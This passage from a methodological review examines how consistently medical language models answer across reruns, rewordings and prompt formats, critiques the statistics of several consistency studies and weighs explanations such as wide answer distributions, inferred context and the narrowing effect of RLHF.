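| Meditron (7 billion) | 0.761, 30.0% | 0.762, 33.5% | 0.010, 2.0% |

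The average scores look fairly high, but the scores are lower on a stricter measure, the share of questions a model answered the same way for all five prompts. On MedQA, that share was 19.5% for Phi-3 Mini, 35.0% for Llama 3.2 and 63.5% for Gemma 2.

Hariprasad concludes from results like Gemma 2's that consistency and accuracy are independent. But five small models are too few to establish how the two are related in general. Some of the differences between models are also uncertain. On MedQA, the gap in accuracy between Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). On PubMedQA, the two models differed clearly in accuracy but not in agreement. The differences in accuracy and agreement were both significant only on MedMCQA, and Hariprasad did not adjust the tests for the number of comparisons.

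Meditron's consistency score of 0.010 on PubMedQA cannot come from the published formula. Meditron was trained on medical texts but not to follow instructions, and 99% of its PubMedQA replies contained no "yes", "no" or "maybe". Hariprasad labels such replies UNKNOWN and states that they stay in the consistency calculation. If UNKNOWN counts as an answer, Meditron gave the same answer almost every time and should score close to 1. Even if its answers had varied, the score could not be below 0.4, because with five replies and four possible labels, at least two replies must match.

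The figure makes sense if UNKNOWN replies never count as matching. Meditron produced 1,000 replies to the 200 questions, and about 10 were usable. At most about 10 replies could then match the majority, and 10 out of 1,000 is 0.010.

If the same rule applied throughout, Phi-3 Mini's agreement on MedQA could not exceed 0.895, because its UNKNOWN rate was 10.5%. In that case, 78% of its usable answers matched the majority, the same share as for Llama 3.2. The reported difference between Phi-3 Mini (0.698) and Llama 3.2 (0.776) would then come entirely from replies in the wrong format. On the same assumption, Meditron's usable answers on MedQA matched the majority about 99% of the time, more than any other model's. Yet its accuracy was only 27–31% under the four prompts that usually produced a usable answer, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

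The way the software extracted answers from the replies may have contributed to this. It took the first A, B, C or D that stood alone, so a reply beginning "A 23-year-old man" would count as option A. Testers should read a sample of raw replies before trusting any score, and should report unusable replies separately from changed answers.

The table also contradicts the claim that roleplay lowered accuracy for every model on every set. Roleplay was Llama 3.2's best prompt on PubMedQA, at 65.0%, and its second best on MedQA. Across the four models with instruction training, roleplay was the worst or joint worst prompt in 8 of 12 cases. Mistral did worst with it on all three sets, so the effect may well be real for some models.

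The largest fall was Phi-3 Mini's on MedQA, from 48.0% with the direct prompt to 26.5% with roleplay. Format may also explain part of this fall. In the printed examples, roleplay led models to start with "The correct answer is", which uses up several of the ten tokens before the answer. Phi-3 Mini gave 105 UNKNOWN replies on MedQA, which could explain the entire fall if they all came from the roleplay prompt. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of a role, because the formal prompt assigns one too.

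### Rewording the question itself

Alkaeed and colleagues changed the clinical text but not the instructions. They ran their 1,761 checked rewordings and the originals on 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They took the most probable of the five option letters as each model's answer instead of asking for a written reply, so random sampling could not affect the answers.

Between 7% and 17% of rewordings changed the answer, depending on the model and the question set. Worst-case instability, the share of questions a model got right on some wordings and wrong on others, was higher, at 15–37%. Llama 3.1 8B was the steadiest model on DiagnosisQA, with 7% of answers changed and an instability of 20%. Qwen 2.5 7B had the lowest share of changed answers on MedQA, also 7%, with an instability of 18%.

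The changes seem to cluster in certain questions. Each question had about nine rewordings, so if every rewording had an independent 10% chance of changing the answer, about 60% of questions would have at least one change. Instability was well below that, although it leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. The spread of sensitivity scores between questions was also about twice as wide as independent changes would produce, which also suggests clustering. A tester can therefore learn more from the unstable questions than from the average.

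Rephrasing the final question was among the most disruptive changes. Replacing clinical terms with everyday ones was also disruptive, particularly on MedQA, which is a concern for chatbots that serve the public because patients use everyday terms. Expanding or introducing abbreviations, or switching between active and passive voice, had less effect.

Worst-case instability can make a poor model look good. The lowest value on MedQA was 15%, for Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, which answered only 29% of the original questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing. The highest was 37%, for Qwen 3 Biomedical, the most accurate model at 72%. A model that is wrong on most questions in every wording has few right answers to lose. A fairer measure would take only the questions that a model answers correctly in their original wording and count how many it gets wrong in at least one rewording.

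Medical training did not reliably make the models more stable. Alkaeed and colleagues compared seven pairs of general and medical models on both question sets. Only one of the 14 differences in variation sensitivity was statistically significant, and there the medical model was less stable. The researchers did not adjust for multiple tests, and 14 comparisons would produce at least one false positive about half the time.

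How an operator runs a model can matter as much as its training. The main results come from models compressed to 4 bits per parameter, which saves memory. The researchers also ran eight of the models at 16 bits and describe the effect of compression as small. The absolute changes were usually small, but compressing Llama 3.1 raised its sensitivity on DiagnosisQA from 0.03 to 0.07 and its instability from 12% to 20%. A hospital that plans to run a compressed model should test the compressed version.

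These figures describe small models that answered without reasoning first. Neither this study nor Hariprasad's includes a frontier model. The imaging test described earlier suggests that stronger models may answer more consistently, but it used a different task and a different score.

Even for small models, changing the wording may matter less than changing the layout. When Sadanandan and Behzadan reordered the answer options, the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma changed its answer on 59.1% of questions on average. Rotating the options to new positions reduced accuracy by up to 27.4 points.

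Those numbers may be too high, because they are hard to reconcile with another experiment in the same paper. MedGemma answered 1,000 questions with the options in four different orders, and the software matched each letter to the text of its option. Accuracy averaged 45.1%, only slightly below the 47.6% for the usual order on the full set. If reordering lowered accuracy by up to 27 points, that average should have been much lower. Perhaps the first experiment did not always match the letters to the reordered options. Comparing the text of the chosen options would avoid this problem in a repeat of the test, since a model that switches from B to D because its option moved there has given the same answer.

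*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tests an earlier generation of models (GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three biomedical models) on 100 MedMCQA questions, with medical terms replaced by synonyms or sentences restructured. It reports that accuracy fell slightly, from 98–99% on the original questions to 94–95% after restructuring.

Those percentages match the paper's "response rate" and are probably not accuracy. The paper defines response rate as the share of replies that are valid, but it applies the definition inconsistently, since one of its examples treats a wrong diagnosis as a failed response. Still, 98% accuracy would be extraordinary for these models, since MedGemma scored 47.6% on MedMCQA and none of Hariprasad's models exceeded 55.5%. At most, the results show that slightly fewer replies were valid after the changes.

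Some of the synonyms were faulty too. The software that chose them replaced "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope" (the instrument). The paper adds little to the findings of the 16-model study, whose rewordings were much better checked.

### When the answer changes and the confidence does not

A model could at least warn users about an unstable answer by becoming less confident. To test this, Alkaeed and colleagues defined confidence as the probability of the chosen option, after scaling the probabilities of the five letters so that they add up to 1. They then calculated the average change across the *n* rewordings of a question:

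ΔC = (1/n) Σ |confidence on the original − confidence on the rewording|

The average shifts in confidence were small, between 0.04 and 0.09. They were almost unrelated to the share of changed answers on DiagnosisQA and only modestly related to it on MedQA. A user could not rely on a shift in confidence to tell that an answer was sensitive to the wording.

Part of the reason is that the formula compares the top option's probability under each wording, even if the top option has changed. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2 under the original wording, and the reverse under a rewording. The model has changed its advice, but its confidence is 0.8 both times, so ΔC is 0. ΔC is also 0 when a near-tie shifts from 0.51 for A to 0.51 for B.

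A tester who has the probabilities can compare the two full answer distributions instead. If p_i and q_i are the probabilities of option *i* under the two wordings, a standard measure of the distance between them is

D = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|

D is 0.6 for the reversal and 0.02 for the near-tie. In the near-tie, the answer letter changed even though what the model computed barely changed.

Alkaeed and colleagues also compared each model's average confidence with its accuracy. These are some of the results for the original MedQA questions.

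| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (3 billion) | 40% | 90% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 38% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 66% | 62% |
| Qwen 3 Biomedical (8 billion) | 72% | 73% |
| Meditron 3 (8 billion) | 59% | 50% |

Qwen 2.5 and Mistral were highly overconfident. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 Biomedical had average confidence close to their accuracy, and Meditron 3 was underconfident. Across all 16 models, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.41 on DiagnosisQA and 0.18 on MedQA, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

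So a user cannot pick the more accurate of two models by choosing the more confident one. These correlations do not show whether a single model's confident answers are more reliable than its doubtful ones, which a clinician reading one answer would need to know. The confidence in the table also comes from the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters, which an ordinary user never sees. A model's written claim to be "90% sure" may not match them.

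### Scoring written answers

Real patients rarely offer a chatbot five lettered options, and written replies are harder to compare.

Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) propose four scores for this situation in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* of language models. They tested the scores on 518 US medical licensing questions, rewritten so that the model had to name the diagnosis itself, and on 90 rare-disease cases from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US research programme for patients whose illnesses doctors could not identify. The Network cases were not public, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

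The models, all now old, were ChatGPT-4, the smaller ChatGPT-4o-mini, and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. Each model answered every case 100 times with each of five prompts, at a temperature of 0.5, for a total of 912,000 replies. The prompts specified different styles of reasoning, such as listing possible diagnoses first, relying on clinical associations, or updating probabilities as evidence comes in.

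The score for *semantic repeatability* starts by converting every reply to an embedding. It then takes the average cosine similarity between all pairs of replies to the same prompt and rescales it to run from 0 to 1:

S = (average cosine similarity + 1) / 2

The rescaling makes differences look smaller. An average similarity of 0.6 becomes 0.8, and 0.8 becomes 0.9. Embeddings also often miss negation, so two long replies may score as very similar even if one concludes that the patient has meningitis and the other that she doesn't.

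For *internal repeatability*, Shyr and colleagues calculate the entropy of the model's probabilities at each token, using only the 30 most likely tokens, and average it over the reply and over all the runs:

R = 1 − (average entropy) / log₂ 30

A score of 1 means the model had only one likely continuation at every step. The average covers the whole reply except filler words, so it reflects uncertainty about phrasing as well as about the diagnosis. A reply might have many points where "suggests" and "indicates" were both likely, but only one where more than one disease was likely.

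The other two scores measure *reproducibility*, meaning agreement between the five prompts. The semantic version averages the embeddings of the 100 replies to each prompt and compares the averages. This isolates the effect of the prompt, but the score can be high even when individual replies disagree. If every prompt produced "meningitis" half the time and "migraine" half the time, the five averages would be almost the same. The internal version compares the average entropy under each prompt. If one prompt led to "meningitis" with 90% probability and another led to "migraine" with 90% probability, their entropies could be equal, which would give a perfect score. Like ΔC, this score can therefore miss a complete change of diagnosis.

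The scores varied less between prompts for the rare-disease cases than for the licensing questions. The paper's abstract says the responses were less variable, which is a different claim. Scores can vary little between prompts and still all be low. Shyr and colleagues suggest that the complexity of real cases may limit what a model can plausibly write, and that the longer, more detailed case notes may also play a part.

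Llama 3.2, the smallest of the three models, had the highest semantic reproducibility on both sets. The researchers suggest that a model with less capacity may be less likely to fit its replies to the pattern of each prompt. Its replies may also have been generic or repeated much of the case description. The embeddings alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Shyr and colleagues also checked whether ChatGPT-4 was more repeatable on the licensing questions where its diagnosis was correct. Internal repeatability was higher for correct diagnoses under the prompt that relied on clinical associations, but they found no significant difference under the other four prompts. Reproducibility had no significant relationship with accuracy.

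This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the researchers did not grade the 100 new replies. They took their right and wrong labels from an earlier study by Savage and colleagues, in which physicians had reviewed ChatGPT-4's answers to the same questions. If the model diagnoses a case correctly 60% of the time, that question could be labelled right or wrong depending on which answer the physicians saw. Such labels would make any real link between repeatability and accuracy harder to detect.

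For advice such as the reply about apixaban and ibuprofen, a tester can avoid most of these problems by reducing each reply to a decision before comparing the replies. The categories could be "avoid", "fine for a few days", "ask a clinician first" and "no clear advice". Two people who have not seen the wording of the prompts can sort a sample of replies, and the tester can check how often they agree. The tester can then calculate majority agreement and entropy in the same way as for lettered options. The embeddings can still help find replies with the same decision but different reasons or warnings, which a person should read.

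## Finding out why the answers change

Suppose a tester sends the apixaban question in five fair wordings, several times each, and sorts the replies by decision. Overall, 60% say "avoid" and 40% say "fine". The model may be giving either answer at random, whatever the wording, or three of the wordings may always produce "avoid" and the other two "fine".

The difference matters to patients because random variation is easier for them to notice. If the answer varies at random, a patient who asks again may get the other answer and learn that the first was uncertain. But if the answer depends on the wording, she can send the same message ten times, get the same reply each time, and never find out that her phrasing determined it.

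### What the broad-prior hypothesis claims

Charlie's phrase "an extremely wide prior on the correct answer" is slightly loose. A prior comes before the evidence, but a model that is about to answer has already read the prompt. What he describes is a wide answer distribution, written P(*a* | *x*) for answer *a* and prompt *x*. Stated precisely, the broad-prior hypothesis makes three claims:

1. For many medical questions, the model's answer distribution covers several different answers.
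2. The distribution is nearly the same for every fair wording of a question.
3. Each reply is a random draw from it.

Charlie's explanation depends on an assumption he did not state, that the distribution of answers is the same for every fair wording of the question. If the distribution changed with the wording, the wording would be part of the reason the answers change.

If this explanation is right, reruns of one prompt at temperature 1 should disagree about as often as answers to different wordings do. At temperature 0 there is no random draw, so rewording should change an answer only when two options are almost tied. The changes should also have no consistent direction, unlike the demographic differences that Omar reported.

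Charlie thinks medicine lacks a good answer to most of its questions. If that is why the distribution is wide, reruns should disagree more on questions where doctors disagree. But the distribution can also be wide for a settled fact that the model learned badly, so the hypothesis could still be true if this prediction fails.

### A rival account: the wording suggests a context

Charlie's speculation about personas suggests another explanation. A model's training text includes drug references, patient leaflets, exam answers and forum posts, which answer the same question differently. The wording of a prompt is evidence of who is asking, who is answering and what kind of task it is. On the inferred-context account, the model has a nearly fixed answer for each combination of these, and rewording the prompt changes the answer by changing which combination seems likely.

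If *q* is the medical question, *x* its wording and *c* a possible context, the account can be written as a mixture:

P(*a* | *x*) = Σ_c P(*c* | *x*) P(*a* | *q*, *c*)

A fair rewording does not change *q* and can affect only P(*c* | *x*). Suppose there are two contexts for the apixaban question, a professional reference and a casual chat. The model outputs "avoid" with probability 0.98 in the professional context and 0.10 in the casual one.

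| Wording | Probability of the professional context | Probability of "avoid" |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical shorthand | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Plain but careful English | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Chatty message | 0.20 | 0.28 |

In the middle row, the wording leaves the context ambiguous, so reruns split 54/46, just as they would if the model were unsure about the medicine. To tell the two causes apart, a tester can state the context, for example that the person asking is a hospital pharmacist. If the reruns then agree, the ambiguity probably caused the split. If they still split, the model is unsure even with the context stated.

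Charlie similarly suggested stating the relevant values and theories in the prompt and giving the model a set of papers to cite, so that the evidence stays the same. But Yun and colleagues found contradictory answers even when the evidence was held constant, so gaps in the evidence are not the whole explanation.

The mixture formula can fit any pattern of answers if the tester invents enough contexts. It becomes a testable explanation only if the tester names the contexts in advance and predicts the direction of the change, for example that chatty wordings will produce fewer warnings.

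### More mundane causes

Near ties, option order and unusable replies can also change the counts, and each leaves a different trace.

| Cause | Reruns of one wording | Different wordings | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide answer distribution | Disagree | Give about the same split | Compare settled and unsettled questions |
| Inferred context | Mostly agree, unless the context is ambiguous | Give different splits | State who is asking |
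| Near tie | Disagree at temperature 1, agree at 0 | Give slightly different splits, but can reverse the answer at temperature 0 | Estimate the probabilities from many runs |
| Option order | Agree while the order stays the same | Agree while the order stays the same | Shuffle the options and compare their text |
| Unusable replies | Depend on the length and format of the reply | Depend on the length and format of the reply | Read the raw replies |

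A near tie is a wide distribution with two leading answers, but it has its own row because it looks so different at temperature 0.

Researchers can mistake replies cut off by a token limit for refusals. In *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, Tian (2026) had seven open models rate "a human" and "an AI system" from 1 to 7 on attributes such as creativity and reliability. Of the 6,784 replies, 13.7% contained no usable rating, and the first version of the article described most of those as genuine refusals. Tian later found that 98.2% of them had stopped exactly at the 12-token limit and withdrew the description. Some were real refusals, but others were cut off before they gave a number, such as "As a responsible and honest assistant, I would rate the emotional". A tester could easily make the same mistake with medical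 answers and report the effect of a short token limit as caution by the model.

### Splitting the variance

To separate random picking from the effect of wording, the tester needs several runs of each wording. Score each reply 1 if it gives answer A ("avoid") and 0 if it doesn't. Let p_i be the probability of A under wording *i*, and let p̄ be the average over *k* wordings. The total variance then divides exactly into two parts:

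p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/k) Σ p_i(1 − p_i) + (1/k) Σ (p_i − p̄)²

The left-hand side is the total variance. The sum of p_i(1 − p_i) is the variance *within* wordings, which measures how much reruns of the same wording disagree. The sum of squared differences is the variance *between* wordings, which measures how far the wordings differ from one another.

Here are three imaginary models, each of which gives answer A 60% of the time overall.

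| | Probability of A under each of five wordings | Variance within wordings | Variance between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Model E | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Model F | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.105 | 0.135 |

Model D behaves as the broad-prior hypothesis predicts. Model E's answer depends entirely on the wording, as the inferred-context account predicts when every wording makes the context clear. Model F shows a mixture of the two patterns, with 56% of the variance in its answers occurring between wordings.

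Running each wording once is not enough to distinguish these models. Model E would always give three As and two Bs. Model D would give that split 35% of the time, and would usually give some other mix of As and Bs that looks just as much like sensitivity to wording.

Ten runs per wording are much better, though chance still has some effect. Model D's share of A answers would vary between wordings with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so shares of 0.5 for one wording and 0.8 for another would be unremarkable. About a tenth of the total variance would appear to lie between wordings even though none of it does. To allow for this, the tester can shuffle the 50 answers among the five wordings a thousand times and count how often the between-wording share of variance is at least as large as in the real data.

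Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, use a split like this and call the between-wording part "epistemic" and the within-wording part "aleatoric". These labels can be confusing, because variation that counts as "aleatoric" may come from a lack of knowledge. For example, a model that has learned the guidance on apixaban poorly may answer the same wording differently across reruns. Describing the two parts by how the tester measures them is safer.

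With more than two possible answers, the entropy of all the answers together divides in the same way, into the average entropy within each wording and a remainder from differences between wordings. In either case, the wordings must all measure the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes this a formal assumption and requires wordings to keep the same task, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring. If one wording omits the mother's dose, the between-wording variance includes a reasonable response to missing information.

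### Why single runs overstate the effect of wording

Many published measurements use one run per wording. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied typing errors, stray characters, added context and paraphrases to general tests of knowledge and reasoning. They found that these changes could account for up to half of the variance in whether a given model's answers were right. They acknowledge that this figure is an upper bound, because one run per wording cannot separate the effect of the changes from ordinary variation between reruns.

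This problem affects their average accuracy figures less, because random variation largely cancels out over many questions. Across six multiple-choice tests, the most damaging paraphrase lowered accuracy by an average of 0.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7% for GPT-5. The most damaging word-level change, such as a typing or spacing error, lowered it by 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3% for GPT-5. Wording still affected recent models, at least when they answered with little or no reasoning (GPT-5 ran in its minimal reasoning mode). The tests were not medical, and a split based on right and wrong answers misses any switch from one wrong answer to another.

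Variation between reruns of the same prompt can be large enough to matter. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), reruns accounted for 11% of the variance in how original the ideas were, compared with 36% for prompts, but 34% of the variance in how many ideas a model produced, compared with 4% for prompts. A researcher who took one sample per prompt would have attributed much of the rerun variation in the number of ideas to the prompts.

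Setting the temperature to 0 avoids most of the variation between reruns but changes what the tester measures. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses ten reruns of one standard wording to measure sampling noise, then 30 other versions of the prompt at temperature 0 to measure sensitivity to wording. Both figures are useful, but they can't be added to get the total variation. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the probability of A is 0.55 with one wording and 0.45 with another. At temperature 1, the variance between the wordings is 0.0025, or 1% of the total. At temperature 0, the model answers A to the first wording and B to the second, so the variance between them is 0.25.

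### Fifty dilemmas, ten runs each

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on whether recent models pick medical answers at random. It introduces ValuePrism, a test built from 50 clinical dilemmas. In one of them, a baby born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator with severe bleeding in the brain. Her parents want all treatment to continue, but several clinicians think more procedures would be disproportionate. The model must recommend continuing intensive care or moving to comfort care, and hospital policy and the law permit either.

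Twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, answered each dilemma ten times at temperature 1. Twenty-five US physicians answered each dilemma once. GPT-4o-mini extracted the decision from each model's prose reply, and its extractions matched a human reviewer's on all 50 replies sampled.

Eleven of the twelve models had a median entropy of zero, so each gave the same answer every time on at least half of the dilemmas. The typical model gave at least nine matching answers out of ten on 82% of the dilemmas. A model with a 60/40 split on every dilemma would do that only about 5% of the time. The physicians disagreed far more, with a median entropy of 0.855 bits, which corresponds to 18 physicians choosing one option and 7 the other.

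The models also did not vary more on the dilemmas that divided the physicians. For each model, Chandak and colleagues calculated the correlation between its entropy on each dilemma and the physicians' entropy. The correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.29 and averaged −0.005. Because most of the models' entropies were zero or close to it, each correlation depends on a small number of dilemmas, and the analysis could have missed a weak relationship. But an average so close to zero across twelve models would be unlikely if their answers varied more where doctors disagree.

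The instruction to choose one option does not explain the consistency. Chandak and colleagues removed it and retested ten of the models, which still recommended one of the two options in about 99% of replies. The median share of dilemmas with near-perfect agreement fell only from 80% to 77%. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached near-perfect agreement on 92% of dilemmas, compared with 80% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2. But the two models' usual recommendations differed on 6 of the 50 dilemmas, so a patient could get one firm recommendation before an update and the opposite one after it.

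The researchers also tested whether rewording a dilemma changed the answers of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They rewrote the phrases in each dilemma that expressed a value, changing between 20% and 100% of the words, and counted how often a reply differed from the model's usual answer to the original. The average rate was 3% when they reran the original and stayed below 9% for every degree of rewording. It rose to 23% when they reversed the meaning of a phrase, so that a patient who had wanted one treatment now wanted the other.

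Chandak and colleagues describe the paraphrase rates as statistically indistinguishable from the rerun rate. That is a little too strong, since the average may have doubled or more with paraphrasing. Their comparison used ranks, which can miss large effects of wording in a few dilemmas. Still, neither rerunning nor rewording changed many answers, so there was little variance to divide between them.

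A similar pattern appears outside medicine. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Qwen3 gave nearly all their answers the same way when researchers rephrased yes-or-no questions, while Llama 3.1, an older model, split its answers more evenly.

### What the dilemmas leave open

ValuePrism tests choices between values, while the broad-prior hypothesis concerns beliefs about the correct answer. The physicians who reviewed the candidate dilemmas rejected 60 of 110, often because the decision depended mainly on clinical evidence. This removed many of the questions Charlie had in mind, such as whether a treatment works for a patient whom no trial has studied.

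The comparison with physicians is also uneven. Each physician answered once, so their entropy measures disagreement between people, while a model's entropy measures how much its own answers vary between runs. A single physician who saw the same dilemma ten times might be just as consistent as the models. The physicians also saw the two options in random order, whereas the models appear to have been given them in the same order in all ten runs. A model that tended to choose the first option would therefore look more decided than it is.

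The design is also a weak test of the inferred-context account. Every prompt described the model as an experienced physician advising a patient, including those in the retest without the forced choice. When a prompt already states the speaker, the listener and the task, the model has little left to infer from the phrasing, so the account would predict that rewording has only small effects. A better test would use real patient messages, which rarely assign the chatbot a profession.

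### Where physicians divide, models pick a side

*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to everyday medical advice. It gave seven models a survey that 137 primary-care physicians had answered in 2017. The survey described two patients, each in a long and a short visit, and listed 12 or 13 services, such as advice on diet or exercise. Respondents rated how likely they were to raise each service, from 1 to 5. Most of the models were small or fast versions from 2025, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

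The researchers counted how often respondents gave a service a high rating (4 or 5). When at least 75% or at most 25% of the physicians did so, the models matched them in 94% of comparisons (197 of 210). When the physicians were more divided, the models matched them in 21% (30 of 140). The paper does not fully explain what counts as a match, but the numbers make most sense if a model matched when its share of high ratings fell in the same range as the physicians'. If so, when physicians were divided, the models' ratings usually split at least three to one. For example, 38% of physicians gave a high rating to lifestyle advice in short visits, compared with 8.8% of the simulated physicians that the models played.

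The models' ratings also varied less than the physicians'. Depending on the scenario, the median standard deviation was 0.40 to 0.55 points for the models and 0.77 to 1.39 for the physicians. Both groups' ratings spread out more in the short visits, so the models' spread responded at least somewhat to how difficult the choice was.

Each prompt gave the model a different fictional physician, with a particular age, sex, length of experience, working hours and type of practice. The spread therefore combines random variation with any effect of the persona, and the study cannot separate them. Even with both sources of variation, the answers for 137 personas varied less than those of 137 real physicians, which counts mildly against a strong version of the inferred-context account. But a physician's age or working hours may be a weak clue to what advice they would give, and every prompt set the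 same task and included an instruction to follow the guidelines of May 2017. Results were also similar across three different layouts of the instructions.

### Stable reruns, unstable wordings

Tian's study of ratings of humans and AI systems shows a pattern much closer to Model E. Each model answered every prompt five or eight times at temperature 0.7, in English and Chinese, with four question templates. The typical model gave the same usable rating on every run for 71% of the prompts, and its ratings differed by no more than one point for 90% of them.

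Tian then calculated how much higher or lower each model rated the AI system than the human on each attribute, and checked whether those differences were consistent across runs, templates and languages. Results from the odd-numbered and even-numbered runs correlated at 0.98, but results from different templates correlated at only 0.53 on average, and results from the two languages at 0.56. A researcher who reran a single template many times would have become very sure of a result that another template might not reproduce.

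Some of that gap comes from unfair rewording. One English template referred to the human as "it", as in "Score a human on how creative it is", and the corresponding template agreed least with the others. Even so, the best-matched pair of templates correlated at 0.73, well below the agreement between reruns. The models had between 2 billion and 80 billion parameters, and rating humanity's creativity has little in common with checking a drug interaction. The method still carries over to medicine, because only combining repeated runs with several templates could reveal the pattern.

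### How post-training narrows the spread

Training may partly explain why a model reliably repeats the same answer to a question that divides experts. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text. If 60% of similar passages use "avoid" and 40% use "fine", the best prediction is a 60/40 split. Developers then use *post-training* to turn the model into an assistant, often by rewarding the replies that people rate highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

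The usual form of RLHF rewards highly rated replies and penalises the model for moving too far from its original probabilities. The best possible result under that arrangement is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

where *r* is the reward for the reply and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose "avoid" earns a reward that is 3β higher than "fine". Its odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × e³, or about 30, so its probability goes from 60% to 97%. The model has learned which reply people prefer, but it may have learned nothing new about bleeding. If β is small, even a slight preference among the raters has this effect.

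Cox and colleagues looked for the consequences by comparing the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model, which had only been pre-trained, with the chat version, which had also been through RLHF. Each model answered 1,000 general knowledge questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, giving twelve answers to each. The researchers divided the twelve answers among different numbers of paraphrases and calculated what share of the variance lay between paraphrases. The share was higher for the chat model throughout, and they concluded that post-training may make models more sensitive to wording.

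That result may be an artefact of the formula. To avoid dividing by zero when all twelve answers are identical, the researchers added a small constant to the top of the fraction and twice that constant to the bottom. A question with twelve identical answers therefore gets a share of 50%, although its answers show no sensitivity to wording. A model that gives identical answers more often will get more of these 50% scores.

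The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Suppose that neither model is sensitive to wording, and that on TriviaQA the base model gives twelve identical answers to 52% of questions and the chat model to 64%. Those percentages are invented to fit the first row of the table below. The remaining questions get the share that Cox and colleagues expect from chance alone, 1 divided by the number of runs per paraphrase.

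| Paraphrases × runs | Base: reported | Base: no sensitivity | Chat: reported | Chat: no sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 6 | 34.0% | 34% | 38.0% | 38% |
| 3 × 4 | 38.0% | 38% | 40.7% | 41% |
| 4 × 3 | 44.2% | 42% | 46.3% | 44% |
| 6 × 2 | 52.8% | 50% | 53.5% | 50% |

The fit is close enough that the reported shares can't establish a difference in sensitivity. If anything, they suggest that the chat model gave identical answers more often, which is a sign of a narrower distribution. Anyone repeating the experiment should report the shares of identical answers, because they would settle the question.

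Another result in the same paper is harder to explain away. Cox and colleagues used the amount of disagreement among a model's answers to predict whether an answer was right, and scored the predictions with AUROC, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. For the chat model, the AUROC on TriviaQA was 79.2% with twelve runs of a single wording and 83.6% with two runs of each of six paraphrases. On Natural Questions, it rose from 68.1% to 73.1%. The base model's AUROC hardly changed, rising from 87.5% to 88.1% on TriviaQA and from 77.8% to 77.9% on Natural Questions.

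So for the chat model, rewording the question revealed uncertainty that rerunning it had missed. This would be expected if post-training had narrowed the range of answers to each wording without making the answers agree across wordings. GPT-3.5 showed a similar effect on TriviaQA, where six answers to six paraphrases predicted errors about as well as twelve answers to one wording (84.9% and 83.5%).

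These results come from old models and trivia questions. The consistency of newer models in ValuePrism fits the same explanation, but neither Chandak and colleagues nor Tian had base models for comparison. Other changes between generations, such as better knowledge or longer reasoning before an answer, could also make reruns agree.

### Which part of the hypothesis survives

Reruns by Pinhanez and colleagues showed that random picking makes small open models' answers vary. But rewording a question also changes these models' answers when nothing is picked at random, so random picking is not the whole explanation even for them.

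The evidence suggests that recent frontier models don't pick their answers at random from an "extremely wide" distribution. They usually repeated their recommendation on dilemmas that split a panel of physicians, and they showed no clear tendency to vary more where the physicians disagreed more. But Charlie was explaining results from older systems. In the discussion below *There is no METR for medical AI*, he had already pointed out that the models Omar's group tested were about a year and a half behind the frontier.

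A weaker version of his idea remains plausible. A model may learn a wide spread of answers in pre-training, which post-training may then narrow to a single confident reply for each wording. The uncertainty would still exist, but rerunning the question would no longer reveal it. Results from Llama 2 offer some support for this, but nobody can check it on closed models unless their developers release the base versions or run the comparison themselves.

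The inferred-context account, in which answers depend on what the model infers about the asker or the task, explains more of the remaining evidence. In particular, it would explain why answers differ between demographic groups in a consistent direction, and why answers in Tian's study were more stable when the same prompt was rerun than when its template changed. The account is still largely conjecture, because these results show that answers depend on the prompt but not that such inferences are the reason.

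A fairly small experiment could test both explanations on the factual questions that ValuePrism left out. A tester could take 20 questions that good trials have settled and 20 that they have not, write five fair wordings of each, and run every wording ten times with and ten times without a sentence stating who is asking, for a total of 4,000 replies. If Charlie's original explanation is right, repeated runs of the same wording will give different answers, more often on the unsettled questions, and the added sentence will make little difference. If context explains the changes, answers will differ between wordings, and stating who is asking will make them agree more.

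## What a consistency score rewards

A model can get a high consistency score because it has learned the answer or because it simply favours an option, and the score doesn't show which. Some evaluators still give the score a lot of weight. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026), for example, treats agreement between runs as a "co-equal evaluation axis" alongside accuracy.

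### One patient, two diagnoses

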